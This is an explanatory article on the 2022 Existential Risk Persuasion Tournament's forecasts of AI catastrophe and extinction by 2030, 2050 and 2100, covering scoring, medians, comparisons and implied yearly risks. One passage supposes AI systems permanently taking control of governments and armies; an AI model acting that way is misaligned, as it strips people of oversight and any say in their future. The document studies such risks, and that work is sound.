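# AI catastrophe and extinction forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100 from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

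## The tournament and the two AI questions

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a forecasting competition about dangers that could kill a large share of humanity or all of it. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to improve predictions, ran it from June to October 2022. Participants estimated the probability of disasters from artificial intelligence (AI), nuclear war, pandemics and climate change by dates as late as 2100, and debated their estimates in writing. Forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

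The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes two groups of participants. The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biology, climate or existential risk in general. The superforecasters had a record of accuracy on short-run questions, mostly about geopolitics and economics, in earlier Good Judgment tournaments, which grew out of the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock at the University of Pennsylvania. Tetlock's research team also set up the XPT. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, explains the hope that the two groups would settle on good predictions together if they could talk to each other and were paid for accuracy. They still disagreed at the close, when the median AI expert put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

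The organisers had set out the reasons for such a tournament, and ten difficulties it would face, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022). The first difficulty is a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Forecasts about next year's AI benchmarks can soon be checked but bear only loosely on extinction, while forecasts about extinction itself can't be checked until it is too late to act. The organisers proposed asking both kinds of question, so the XPT's 59 questions had horizons ranging from under three years to several decades.

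### Stages, payments and participants

The tournament had four stages. In the first, participants made forecasts alone and, with the organisers' encouragement, wrote down their reasons. In the second, superforecasters worked in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. In the third, the organisers put superforecasters and experts together in mixed teams. In the fourth, participants could read another team's work and revise their forecasts a final time.

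Each team also combined its members' reasons into a wiki, according to a post on the tournament's wider questions that Williams wrote with FRI. The wiki gave the strongest case for the team's median forecast, the case for any lower or higher forecast that the team found plausible, and the points on which members still disagreed. These wikis, also called rationales, are the main record of why people forecast as they did. Members kept their own forecasts throughout, and the published figures for each group come from those individual forecasts.

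The tournament's persuasion stages lasted nearly three months, and the organisers asked each participant to concentrate on at least 15 assigned questions and to look at more if possible. AI was one subject among many, so a team that wanted to spend a month on how suddenly AI might surpass human ability still had dozens of other questions to consider.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, written by the organisers, describes incentives for both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Accuracy was measured against what happened for short-run questions, and against what other forecasters believed for dates after 2030. Good rationales could win separate prizes, and one participant recalled that the pay also rewarded people simply for continuing to take part.

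The tournament had 169 participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to FRI's working paper. Some of FRI's forum posts swap the totals for the two groups.

| Field | Experts |
|---|---|
| AI | 32 |
| Existential risk in general | 15 |
| Biological risk | 12 |
| Nuclear risk | 12 |
| Climate | 9 |

The organisers looked for experts at university departments, company laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk, and they advertised on blogs and Twitter. Two analysts sorted applicants by publications and work history, and a third settled their disagreements. Those chosen included graduate students and think-tank generalists as well as well-published AI researchers. In a survey, 44% of the experts and 11% of the superforecasters said they had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk.

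Who counts as a "domain expert" depends on the question. On AI, only the 32 AI experts do, and a nuclear weapons specialist counts as a non-domain expert. The domain experts' AI forecasts therefore come from at most 32 people, compared with as many as 89 superforecasters. The 32 were also not a random sample of the AI profession, since they were willing to spend months on a tournament about human extinction. Many of the tournament's experts had ties to the effective altruism movement, and about half of the experts dropped out before the end.

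### What the two questions count

The XPT asked for the probability of two AI outcomes by the end of 2030, 2050 and 2100. AI catastrophe meant that AI would cause the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. AI extinction meant that AI would "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000". Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, describes these in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* as two types of existential catastrophe, which the organisers chose to ask about separately.

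With a world population of about 8 billion, the 10% threshold means more than 800 million deaths (a calculation, like the other population figures below). Alexander doubts that anything in recorded history would meet it. By his figures, the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of the world's people, but over decades. A fifth spread evenly over thirty years is little more than 3% in any five-year period.

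The extinction question resolves "yes" if fewer than 5,000 people survive, so it does not require everyone to die. Five thousand is less than one in a million of the people now alive. One XPT team estimated that the world's uncontacted peoples alone number about ten thousand. If only they survived a disaster, the question would resolve "no". A disaster that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave some 800,000 people and would count only as a catastrophe.

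Almost any extinction caused by AI would also count as a catastrophe. If the population fell by exactly a tenth every five years from 2022, about 1.5 billion people would still be alive in 2100, so any killing fast enough to reduce it to 5,000 by then would have to cross the catastrophe threshold. (An AI that somehow ended human births might be an exception.) A consistent forecaster should therefore give catastrophe at least as high a probability as extinction. The difference between the two probabilities is roughly the chance of an AI disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity but leaves more than 5,000 survivors.

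The AI questions cover deaths that AI causes, whether or not an AI system intends to kill people. Forecasters read "cause" broadly. In their rationales, teams considered pathogens that an AI might release by accident or on purpose, and nuclear war after armed forces had let AI into their strategic planning. In the second case, nuclear weapons would kill people directly, so somebody has to judge whether the war would have happened without the AI. A nuclear war in which AI played no real part belongs under the XPT's nuclear questions, however many people it kills.

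Much of what people fear from AI falls outside both questions. If AI systems took permanent control of the world's governments, armies and factories in 2060, and 8 billion people went on living under them without any say in their future, both questions would resolve "no". They would also resolve "no" if a dictator used AI to rule the world permanently, if AI killed 9% of humanity (some 720 million people) in five years, or if it killed a fifth of humanity at an even pace over twenty years. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) many people compare with the XPT's, defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes the 2060 case. XPT forecasts and forecasts of "AI takeover" are about different events, so a low XPT forecast for extinction is compatible with a high estimate of the chance that humans lose control.

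The organisers probably drew the line here because a count of the living can settle whether a population has fallen below 5,000, while observers might disagree for years over whether humanity had lost control of its future. A count still requires a definition of a human, and Williams gives one for two other XPT questions, on the year of human extinction and the number of people still to be born. It includes any biological creature that descends by live births from the humans of 2022, could have fertile offspring with them, or would be classified in the genus *Homo* by at least half of a hypothetical panel of 100 biology professors. If the same definition applies to the AI questions, humanity would count as extinct in a world populated only by uploaded minds without bodies.

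### Scoring forecasts about 2050 and 2100

Nobody can pay a forecaster in 2022 for being right about 2100, and if humanity went extinct, no forecaster would be alive to be paid. But without some reward, forecasters lose nothing by entering the first number that comes to mind. The organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting other forecasters' answers. The organisers can check those predictions as soon as the tournament closes.

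In the XPT, participants first entered their own probability for an outcome, such as AI catastrophe by 2100. They then predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would answer. The organisers compared those predictions with the groups' actual answers and gave the closest predictions the highest scores. The following invented example uses a simplified rule that adds up the errors in percentage points.

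| | Own forecast | Prediction for superforecasters | Prediction for experts | Total miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8% | 1% | 4% | 1 point |
| Ben | 1% | 1% | 1% | 4 points |
| Groups' real medians | | 1% | 5% | |

Ana predicts the superforecasters' median exactly and misses the experts' median by one point. Ben also gets the superforecasters' median right, but he assumes that the experts agree with them and misses their median by four points, so Ana wins. Her own forecast of 8% is above both medians, but it doesn't count toward her score.

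The theory of why this method should encourage accuracy about AI is clearest in its simplest version, where separate teams study the same question and each earns money for matching the others. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, Alexander explains the logic with the idea of a Schelling point, an answer on which people can converge without talking because it stands out to all of them. If every team expects the others to look for the truth, the truth is the Schelling point, and the way to find it is to do the research.

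Reciprocal scoring has some experimental support. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned some forecasters to the method and others to a proper scoring rule, a payment formula under which people expect to earn the most by reporting honest probabilities for events whose outcomes will soon be known. The two groups were equally accurate, and both beat a control group. This supports the method for questions with checkable answers, but it cannot show that the method works for 2100, since nobody has yet scored a forecast that far ahead. The XPT is not alone in using a substitute for known outcomes. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) review ways of spotting skilled forecasters when questions take years to resolve, and they treat such "intersubjective" measures as a separate category from measures of accuracy and behaviour.

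The XPT also departed from the simple version in ways that weaken the theory. Participants had to predict the answers of two groups, and after weeks of discussion they knew that the groups saw AI differently. Predicting the experts' answer therefore depended partly on what participants believed about experts. An answer could also stand out for reasons other than being true. The background material on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of them 5%, so 5% would have been a reasonable guess at the experts' median even for a participant who had not thought about AI.

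A more damaging objection is that superforecasters may have beaten experts at reciprocal scoring because they knew one another's views, not because they had better judgment. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts, and the superforecasters' whole advantage came from predicting superforecasters. Suppose a superforecaster and an expert both miss the experts' median by 2 points, but the superforecaster misses the superforecasters' median by 0.2 and the expert misses it by 3. Their total errors are 2.2 and 5, and the difference comes entirely from how well each predicted the superforecasters. Superforecasters are a small social circle and have spent a great deal of time discussing forecasts with each other.

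In both groups, the people with higher reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction, so anyone who reads the score as a measure of skill will lean towards the lower numbers. But people who were strongly worried about AI tended to overestimate how worried everybody else was, and that mistake lowers their reciprocal scores whether or not their worry is justified. FRI leaves open whether the scores track accuracy on forecasts decades ahead, and on the evidence so far they deserve little weight in deciding between the groups.

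### Cumulative probabilities and group medians

Every forecast on the two AI questions is a cumulative probability, meaning the chance that the event happens at any time up to the stated date. The figure for 2050 therefore includes the figure for 2030, so someone who gives 1% by 2030 and 3% by 2050 is assigning 2 percentage points to the twenty years in between. A forecaster's probabilities should stay level or rise as the deadline moves later, never fall. One participant complained afterwards of teammates who broke this rule by rating an event more likely by 2030 than by 2050.

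The 2030, 2050 and 2100 deadlines fell a little over 8, 28 and 78 years after forecasting closed.

The organisers summarised each group's forecasts for a given question and date using the median, which is the middle answer when the answers are ordered from lowest to highest, or halfway between the middle two if the number of answers is even. For example, if five forecasters answer 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 5% and 30%, the median is 0.5%, while the average is about 7%, mostly because of the 30% forecast. If that forecast rose to 90%, the average would rise to about 19%, but the median would still be 0.5%.

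Reporting the median matters a lot for forecasts of rare disasters because the answers range over several powers of ten. One superforecaster's initial forecast of AI extinction by 2030 was 21.9%, while the group's final median was 0.0001%, or one in a million. The median protects the group's figure from such outliers and from typing errors, but it also hides the outliers from readers who see only that figure.

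There is evidence that medians improve accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the organisers' later check of the short-run questions, found that the median of participants' forecasts beat individual performance by roughly one standard deviation of individuals' scores. Combining forecasts lets people's separate mistakes cancel out, but it doesn't correct a mistake that most of the group shares, which is the main concern with forecasts about AI in 2100.

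## The forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100

The experts and superforecasters disagreed about the chances of both AI catastrophe and AI extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI results with FRI, gives the median forecasts for all three dates.

| Outcome | Group | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
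| AI catastrophe | Domain experts | 30 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | Domain experts | 29 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The superforecasters' median probability of extinction from AI by 2030 is one in a million, and the experts' is one in 5,000. By 2100, the medians are about one in 260 for the superforecasters and one in 33 for the experts.

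Almost every AI expert answered both questions, but many dropped out before making a final revision, so the experts' medians almost certainly include forecasts by some of those who dropped out.

### How the gap changes with the date

The experts gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters for both outcomes at every date, but the ratio between the two groups' medians is smaller for later dates. The ratios and shares below are calculated from the medians.

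| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe: experts' median divided by superforecasters' | 35 | 7 | 6 |
| Extinction: experts' median divided by superforecasters' | 200 | 37 | 8 |
| Superforecasters: extinction as a share of catastrophe | 1% | 4% | 18% |
| Experts: extinction as a share of catastrophe | 6% | 22% | 25% |

Measured in percentage points, the gap between the groups grows instead. On extinction, they are 0.02 points apart for 2030, about 1 point apart for 2050 and 2.6 points apart for 2100. On catastrophe, the difference rises from a third of a point for 2030 to almost 10 points for 2100. Estimating how many lives are at stake requires the difference in points, and by that measure almost all of the disagreement is about the later decades.

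The ratio of 200 for extinction by 2030 is also fragile because its denominator, the superforecasters' median, is one in a million. If that median had been one in 100,000, the ratio would be 20. Nobody could use a track record to tell which of those two forecasts is more accurate, because checking whether events that a forecaster calls one-in-a-million happen that rarely would take millions of such forecasts. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions with far less extreme probabilities.

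The last two rows of the table show roughly how deadly each group expected an AI catastrophe to be. Nearly any extinction caused by AI would also count as a catastrophe, so dividing the extinction forecast by the catastrophe forecast approximates the chance that a catastrophe would end in extinction. The result is approximate because the middle forecaster on one question may not be the middle forecaster on the other. This chance rises from one in a hundred by 2030 to more than one in six by 2100 for the superforecasters, and from about one in 18 to one in four for the experts. A plausible reason is that an AI disaster before 2030 would involve fairly weak systems, which might help to start a pandemic or a war but would leave billions of survivors.

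Most of the gap between the experts' and superforecasters' extinction forecasts for 2100 comes from their different forecasts for catastrophe. The experts' extinction forecast is 8 times the superforecasters'. Their catastrophe forecast is 5.6 times as high, and their implied chance of extinction given catastrophe is 1.4 times as high. For 2030, their catastrophe forecast is 35 times as high and their implied chance of extinction given catastrophe is 5.7 times as high.

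The two groups' ratios of extinction risk to catastrophe risk are even closer for the risk added after 2050. Between 2050 and 2100, the superforecasters' median rises by 1.4 percentage points for catastrophe and 0.35 points for extinction, so the extinction increase is 25% of the catastrophe increase. The experts' medians rise by 7 and 1.9 points, a ratio of 27%. Subtracting medians is crude, but the result suggests that the two groups had similar ideas of how bad a late-century AI catastrophe would be, even though they disagreed about how likely one was.

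### AI compared with other dangers

The superforecasters gave nuclear war a higher median probability than AI of causing a catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100. For extinction, nuclear war had the higher median only in the 2030 forecast.

| Superforecasters' medians | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 0.50% | 1.83% | 4% |
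| Catastrophe from natural causes | 0.0026% | 0.015% | 0.05% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 0.85% | 3.85% | 9.05% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Extinction from natural causes | 0.0004% | 0.0014% | 0.0043% |
| Extinction from any cause | 0.01% | 0.3% | 1% |

Natural causes here include events such as asteroid strikes and volcanic eruptions, but not natural diseases. Superforecasters considered these four times as likely as AI to cause extinction by 2030. For extinction by 2100, they considered AI almost 90 times as likely a cause as natural events.

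Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, but about a fifth as likely to kill nearly everyone. The order reverses because they thought that people would survive a nuclear war. Their extinction forecast for nuclear weapons is less than 2% of their catastrophe forecast, compared with 18% for AI.

Hadshar describes the superforecasters' AI extinction risk as roughly ten times their nuclear risk by both 2050 and 2100, but the medians differ by factors of only 3 and 5. Hadshar also writes that Ord agrees with the superforecasters on the ratios between risks and differs only on their size. But Ord put AI much further ahead of nuclear war than the superforecasters did. His figures in *The Precipice* are 10% for AI and 0.1% for nuclear war, a factor of 100, though they cover a broader kind of catastrophe and a slightly longer period.

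The tournament had no questions about extinction from engineered diseases, because some of FRI's funders worried that discussing them would spread dangerous information. FRI asked about diseases in the postmortem survey, which ran from November 2022 to February 2023 and didn't reward accuracy. The superforecasters' medians for engineered and natural diseases add up to 1.8% for a catastrophe by 2100 and about 0.012% for extinction.

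The superforecasters' median extinction risks for 2100 from each cause, including diseases, sum to about 0.47%, less than half of the 1% they gave for extinction from any cause. Some of the difference may come from dangers that had no separate question, but the medians for each cause also don't have to add up to the median for the total. Suppose three forecasters each give a 1% chance of extinction, one entirely from AI, one entirely from nuclear war and one entirely from disease. The median for each cause is zero, while the median for the total is 1%. So the table doesn't show that AI accounts for exactly 38% of the superforecasters' total.

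Experts were also more pessimistic about total risk. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) gives their medians for 2100 as 20% for catastrophe and 6% for extinction, compared with 9% and 1% for the superforecasters. It also reports that, in percentage points, the two groups differed most on AI and least on nuclear war. The ratios for extinction by 2100 are similar, however. According to a reader's comment below FRI's announcement, the nuclear experts' median for nuclear extinction was 0.55%, about 7 times the superforecasters' figure. The corresponding ratio for AI is 8.

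That similarity makes it doubtful that the gap on AI comes only from beliefs about AI. FRI found that participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and diseases, so some people seem to have been more inclined to expect disasters of any kind.

Hadshar collects earlier estimates both above and below the superforecasters' median. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 1.9% chance of AI extinction by 2100, five times the superforecasters' median. James Fodor, a critic of high estimates, gave 0.0005% by 2120, several hundred times lower than the superforecasters' median.

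### Where participants would spend money

Superforecasters wanted more work on AI despite the low probabilities they gave. FRI asked all participants, when they joined and again in the postmortem survey, how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to avoid existential risks, and how they would divide the time of 100 new researchers. In a third question, FRI asked them how they would divide $50 billion in a world where nobody spent anything on preventing catastrophes.

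In both surveys, experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share of the $10,000 and of the researchers. Experts also gave AI the largest share of the $50 billion. Superforecasters did the same when they joined, but in the postmortem survey they gave the largest share to nuclear risk and the second largest to AI.

Hadshar suggests that participants thought AI was underfunded given what the world was already spending. This fits the answers well, because both groups gave AI its smallest percentage on the $50 billion question in both surveys. Unlike the $10,000 and the 100 researchers, the $50 billion doesn't come on top of existing efforts.

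These answers show that a low forecast from superforecasters does not necessarily mean they opposed AI safety research. Someone can believe that AI has a 0.38% chance of causing extinction and still want to spend the next $10,000 on reducing that risk, because even a small chance of extinction is worth reducing and few people were working on it in 2022. The answers therefore don't show that superforecasters thought the risk was higher than they had forecast.

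### The best reciprocal scorers

FRI also looked separately at the top fifth of each group by reciprocal score, which measures how well someone predicted other participants' answers. This subset comprised 16 superforecasters and 5 AI experts.

| Top fifth by reciprocal score | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, 16 superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.46% | 1.82% |
| Catastrophe, 5 experts | 0.03% | 0.5% | 3% |
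| Extinction, 16 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.002% | 0.088% |
| Extinction, 5 experts | 0.0003% | 0.08% | 0.24% |

The five experts' median for catastrophe by 2100 is a quarter of the median for all AI experts. Their median for extinction is about a twelfth of the median for all AI experts by 2100, and less than a sixtieth by 2030. The gap between these five and the other AI experts is probably larger, because "all AI experts" includes the five. Their median for extinction by 2100, 0.24%, is also lower than the median for all superforecasters.

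Five answers are too few to establish that the most perceptive experts agreed with the superforecasters. The median of five answers is the third-highest, and replacing one person could move it a long way. If the five were a random sample from a large population of similar experts, the range from their lowest answer to their highest would have a calculated 94% chance of containing that population's median, so even the full range would fall short of the usual 95% standard.

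Selecting the best scorers also removes many of the people with high estimates, because very worried participants lost points for overestimating how worried others were.

### How far individual answers spread

Forecasts differed far more within each group than the two groups' medians differed from each other. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* pools the raw forecasts of AI extinction by 2100 from 163 participants, including superforecasters and experts of all kinds, and expresses them as yearly risks. Converted back into cumulative probabilities, with answers of exactly zero left out, the forecasts are roughly as follows.

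| Position among the 156 answers above zero | AI extinction by 2100 (calculated) |
|---|---|
| Lowest | 1 in 100 billion |
| 5th percentile | 1 in a million |
| Median | 1% |
| 95th percentile | 37% |
| Highest | 92% |

Even after dropping the most extreme tenth of these answers, the highest remaining forecast is about 400,000 times the lowest, but the experts' median is only 8 times the superforecasters'. Whether someone was a superforecaster or an AI expert is therefore a fairly poor predictor of their forecast.

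The AI experts' answers for 2030 spanned about ten powers of ten. Their answers for 2100 were somewhat less scattered, with most between 0.1% and near certainty and two much lower. Superforecasters also differed more about 2030 than about 2100, measured in powers of ten. This is probably because almost everyone thought extinction by 2030 was extremely unlikely, and people have little practice choosing between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

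Ordinary measures of spread work poorly for forecasts this close to zero. The standard deviation of the superforecasters' forecasts for AI extinction by 2030 was 2.6 percentage points, which is 26,000 times their median. A single forecast of about 24%, with the other 87 near zero, would be enough to produce that standard deviation.

Seven of the 163 participants answered exactly zero for AI extinction by 2100, and six of them were superforecasters. Taken literally, zero is an unreasonable forecast, because someone who starts from zero and reasons consistently can never raise the estimate, whatever the evidence. The seven probably meant that the chance was negligible. Their answers hardly affect a median, since zero and one in a billion would both rank at the bottom of the list. Some participants also carelessly rated some events less likely by a later date than by an earlier one. These few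 answers have no visible effect on the group medians in the tables above, which all rise or stay level with time.

The choice of average matters more. The same analysis combines the nonzero forecasts, expressed as yearly risks, in four ways, and the highest result is about 22 times the lowest. The mean is 9 times the median because a few people gave very high probabilities. FRI's headline medians are therefore not enough for a government that wants to give some weight to the minority who considered extinction likely.

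### Confidence intervals and the Unjournal's criticisms

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) published a 95% confidence interval with each median. As one reader pointed out in the discussion below FRI's announcement, these intervals describe uncertainty about what the median member of a group would forecast, not anybody's uncertainty about extinction. They can therefore look surprisingly narrow. For extinction from any cause by 2100, the superforecasters' upper bound is only about twice the lower bound.

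FRI calculated the intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the collected answers, taking the median of each and measuring how much those medians vary. A simpler method gives similar results and shows why the intervals are so narrow. When *n* answers are sorted, a 95% interval for the median covers roughly the answers within √*n* places of the middle. For 88 superforecasters, it runs from about the 35th answer to the 54th. Changing the 34 lowest answers to zero and the 34 highest to 90% would not move either end. For 29 experts, the interval runs from about the 9th answer to the 21st, so it depends on a few people's answers.

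Both methods also treat the answers as independent. If teammates in the XPT influenced each other, the 88 superforecasters gave fewer than 88 independent judgments, and the published intervals should be wider.

Reviewers have raised related complaints. The Unjournal (2024), an organisation that arranges public evaluations of research, published two evaluations of FRI's working paper. It later asked the AI model Claude to compare the working paper with the version that appeared in a journal. The result, *Deep Analysis*, carries a warning that nobody has verified it, so it is weak evidence for the details. It lists four statistical criticisms from the Unjournal's summary of the evaluations:

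- The confidence intervals did not capture the uncertainty properly.
- The paper did not estimate how far forecasts depended on one another.
- It did not carry out statistical inference, meaning formal tests of whether patterns in the sample would hold more widely.
- Its methods of combining forecasts were not appropriate.

The evaluators also asked whether showing participants earlier estimates had pulled their answers towards those numbers. According to the same comparison, FRI's researchers did not reply to the Unjournal in writing. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal article by Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), apparently kept the medians and bootstrapped intervals and added no new tests. The Unjournal acknowledged that its evaluators, or Claude, might have been wrong, or that the changes might not have been warranted.

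The complaint about intervals is fair if readers take them as margins of error for the risk itself. The complaint about dependence is harder to answer, since the tournament was designed to encourage participants to influence each other. But the AI experts were not a random sample of their profession. More elaborate statistics would not change that, and a formal test that treated them as a random sample would seem more rigorous than it was.

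### Percentages and odds

FRI's survey of the public also gives reason to doubt whether people can express very small probabilities. When FRI asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. Another account puts the second median at 1 in 30 million.

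When asked to answer in percentages, the public also gave a median of 2% for AI extinction by 2100, close to the AI experts' 3%. Without the experiment, the public might have seemed to agree independently with the experts.

One explanation is that people asked for a percentage think of numbers between 1 and 99, the range they see in weather forecasts and election polls. "One in a million" is familiar from lotteries and less awkward to write than 0.0001%. But the examples may have mattered as much as the format. Someone who has just read the chance of being killed by lightning has a small number to compare with the chance of extinction. FRI changed the format and added the examples together, so the survey can't separate their effects, and readers of the announcement disagreed about which mattered more.

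An FRI employee, giving a personal view, thought the format had probably affected tournament participants less than the public, because most experts had already formed opinions about these risks and superforecasters regularly work with probabilities. The reader who had raised the problem agreed that the effect would be smaller but said it could still be enormous. He gave the example of superforecasters' estimates falling by a factor of 1,000 and experts' by a factor of 10,000. Dividing the median forecasts for AI extinction by 2100 by those factors gives about 4 in a million for superforecasters and 3 in a million for experts, so the gap between the groups would nearly disappear.

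FRI had not tested this on the tournament's participants when it published the results. The superforecasters' answers are somewhat reassuring, because their median of 0.0001% for 2030 shows that they were willing to enter very small probabilities. The objection applies more strongly to the experts' 3% for 2100, because it is a whole number and they chose it after FRI had shown them a list of earlier estimates in which 5% appeared four times.

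## The yearly risk the forecasts imply

Taken at face value, the medians also imply when each group expected the danger from AI to be greatest. This is hard to see in the cumulative forecasts because the deadlines split 2022 to 2100 into periods of about 8, 20 and 50 years. The experts' median for AI catastrophe rises by 4.65 percentage points between 2030 and 2050 and by 7 points between 2050 and 2100, but the second period is two and a half times as long. A fair comparison requires the hazard rate, which is the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet.

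FRI published no hazard rates for the tournament. The yearly figures below are calculations from the tournament's median forecasts, except for a few from named sources.

### Calculating a hazard rate

Let *F*₁ and *F*₂ be the cumulative probabilities for two dates that lie *T* years apart. The chance of reaching the earlier date without the event is 1 − *F*₁. If the hazard rate then stays at *h*, the chance of reaching the later date without the event is (1 − *F*₁) × e^(−*hT*). This must equal 1 − *F*₂, and solving for *h* gives

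*h* = ln[(1 − *F*₁) / (1 − *F*₂)] / *T*

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the hazard varies between the two dates, the formula gives its average.

For example, the experts' median forecasts for AI catastrophe are 0.35% by 2030 and 5% by 2050, which imply a risk of about 0.24% a year between those dates. The chances of avoiding a catastrophe until 2030 and until 2050 are 0.9965 and 0.95. Dividing the first by the second gives 1.04895, whose natural logarithm is 0.04779. Dividing that by 20 years gives 0.00239 a year.

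Dividing the rise of 4.65 percentage points by 20 years gives 0.23% a year. This is slightly too low, because a first catastrophe can happen after 2030 only if none has happened by then. The error grows as the cumulative probability rises. For 2051–2100, the experts' forecasts imply a yearly risk of 0.14% by simple division and 0.15% by the formula.

The first period starts with a cumulative probability of zero on 31 October 2022, when forecasting closed. Treating each deadline as the end of the year makes that period 8.17 years long. Because *h* is a continuous rate, the chance of the event within one year is 1 − e^(−*h*), but at 0.24% a year this is only about a thousandth smaller than *h*.

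### Hazard rates for the three periods

| Average hazard per year (calculated) | 2022–2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.0012% | 0.036% | 0.028% |
| Catastrophe, experts | 0.043% | 0.24% | 0.15% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.000012% | 0.0015% | 0.0070% |
| Extinction, experts | 0.0024% | 0.054% | 0.039% |

Both groups' forecasts imply that the yearly risk of catastrophe is highest between 2031 and 2050, and the experts' forecasts imply the same for extinction. In the superforecasters' forecasts, the yearly risk of extinction keeps rising, from about one in 8 million before 2031 to one in 67,000 between 2031 and 2050 and one in 14,000 after 2050.

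Three of the four yearly risks rise after 2030 and fall after 2050, but the rises are much larger than the falls. After 2030, the experts' yearly risk of catastrophe becomes almost 6 times as high, their risk of extinction 22 times as high, and the superforecasters' risk of catastrophe 30 times as high. After 2050, these three risks fall by between a fifth and a little over a third. The superforecasters' yearly risk of extinction rises by a factor of about 120 after 2030 and by a further factor of almost 5 after 2050.

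The implied yearly risk is lower after 2050, but it accumulates over fifty years. If no catastrophe happens by the end of 2050, the experts' medians imply a 7.4% chance of one by 2100, higher than their 5% for the period up to 2050.

From 2051 to 2100, the experts' forecasts imply a yearly risk about five and a half times the superforecasters' for both catastrophe and extinction. The experts' cumulative forecast for extinction by 2100 is 8 times the superforecasters'. That ratio is larger partly because the superforecasters saw so little risk before 2050.

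Another way to see the timing is to ask how much of each group's total for 2100 had accumulated by the earlier dates.

| Share of the 2100 probability (calculated) | By 2030 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.5% | 34% |
| Catastrophe, experts | 2.9% | 42% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.03% | 8% |
| Extinction, experts | 0.7% | 37% |
| Any forecast in this range with a constant hazard | 10–11% | 36–38% |

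The superforecasters placed 92% of their extinction risk after 2050. In the other three forecasts, the share of the risk that falls by 2050 is close to what a constant yearly risk would produce. Hardly any of that share falls in the first eight years, so the yearly risk is highest from 2031 to 2050.

Spreading the whole risk evenly over the century, the usual way to compare estimates with different deadlines, removes these differences. In Aird's (2020) database of existential-risk estimates, Ord's figure of about 17% by 2120 for all causes becomes 0.19% a year. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* (Grilo, 2024) did the same with individual XPT forecasts for 2100 and found a median AI extinction risk of 0.0129% a year among answers above zero. Spreading the superforecasters' 0.38% evenly gives 0.0049% a year, which is 400 times the yearly risk their medians imply for 2022–2030 and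 about 70% of the yearly risk for 2051–2100.

### Beliefs that would produce each shape

A constant hazard suits dangers that don't change from year to year. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, give the example of an extinction-level asteroid impact, with a chance of one in 10 million each year. A constant hazard could also describe AI risk if the main danger were already here and stable, such as a fixed yearly chance that a faulty AI system in a military command starts a nuclear war. None of the four AI series fits a constant hazard.

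A rising yearly risk fits the belief that present AI systems are too weak to kill hundreds of millions of people but that later ones will be stronger and will control more of the economy and the armed forces. The yearly risk could then keep rising as long as AI improves, unless protection improves at the same pace. The superforecasters' extinction forecasts imply a yearly risk that rises in this way. Their extinction risk comes later than their catastrophe risk, plausibly because killing people in the most remote places would take much more capable systems than killing a tenth of humanity. Some XPT teams argued that the logistics of extinction would be extremely hard, according to Hadshar's summary of their rationales.

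A peaked hazard fits the belief that the dangerous time is a transition, when AI is powerful enough to cause a disaster and people have not yet learned to control it. On this view, the hazard later falls because safety methods, laws and defences catch up. Fear of the danger might help lower the hazard because, as Rowe and Beard point out, a high estimate of a risk can lead to greater efforts against it and so make the disaster less likely. A forecaster who expected AI to frighten governments in the 2030s could reasonably assign a lower hazard to later decades.

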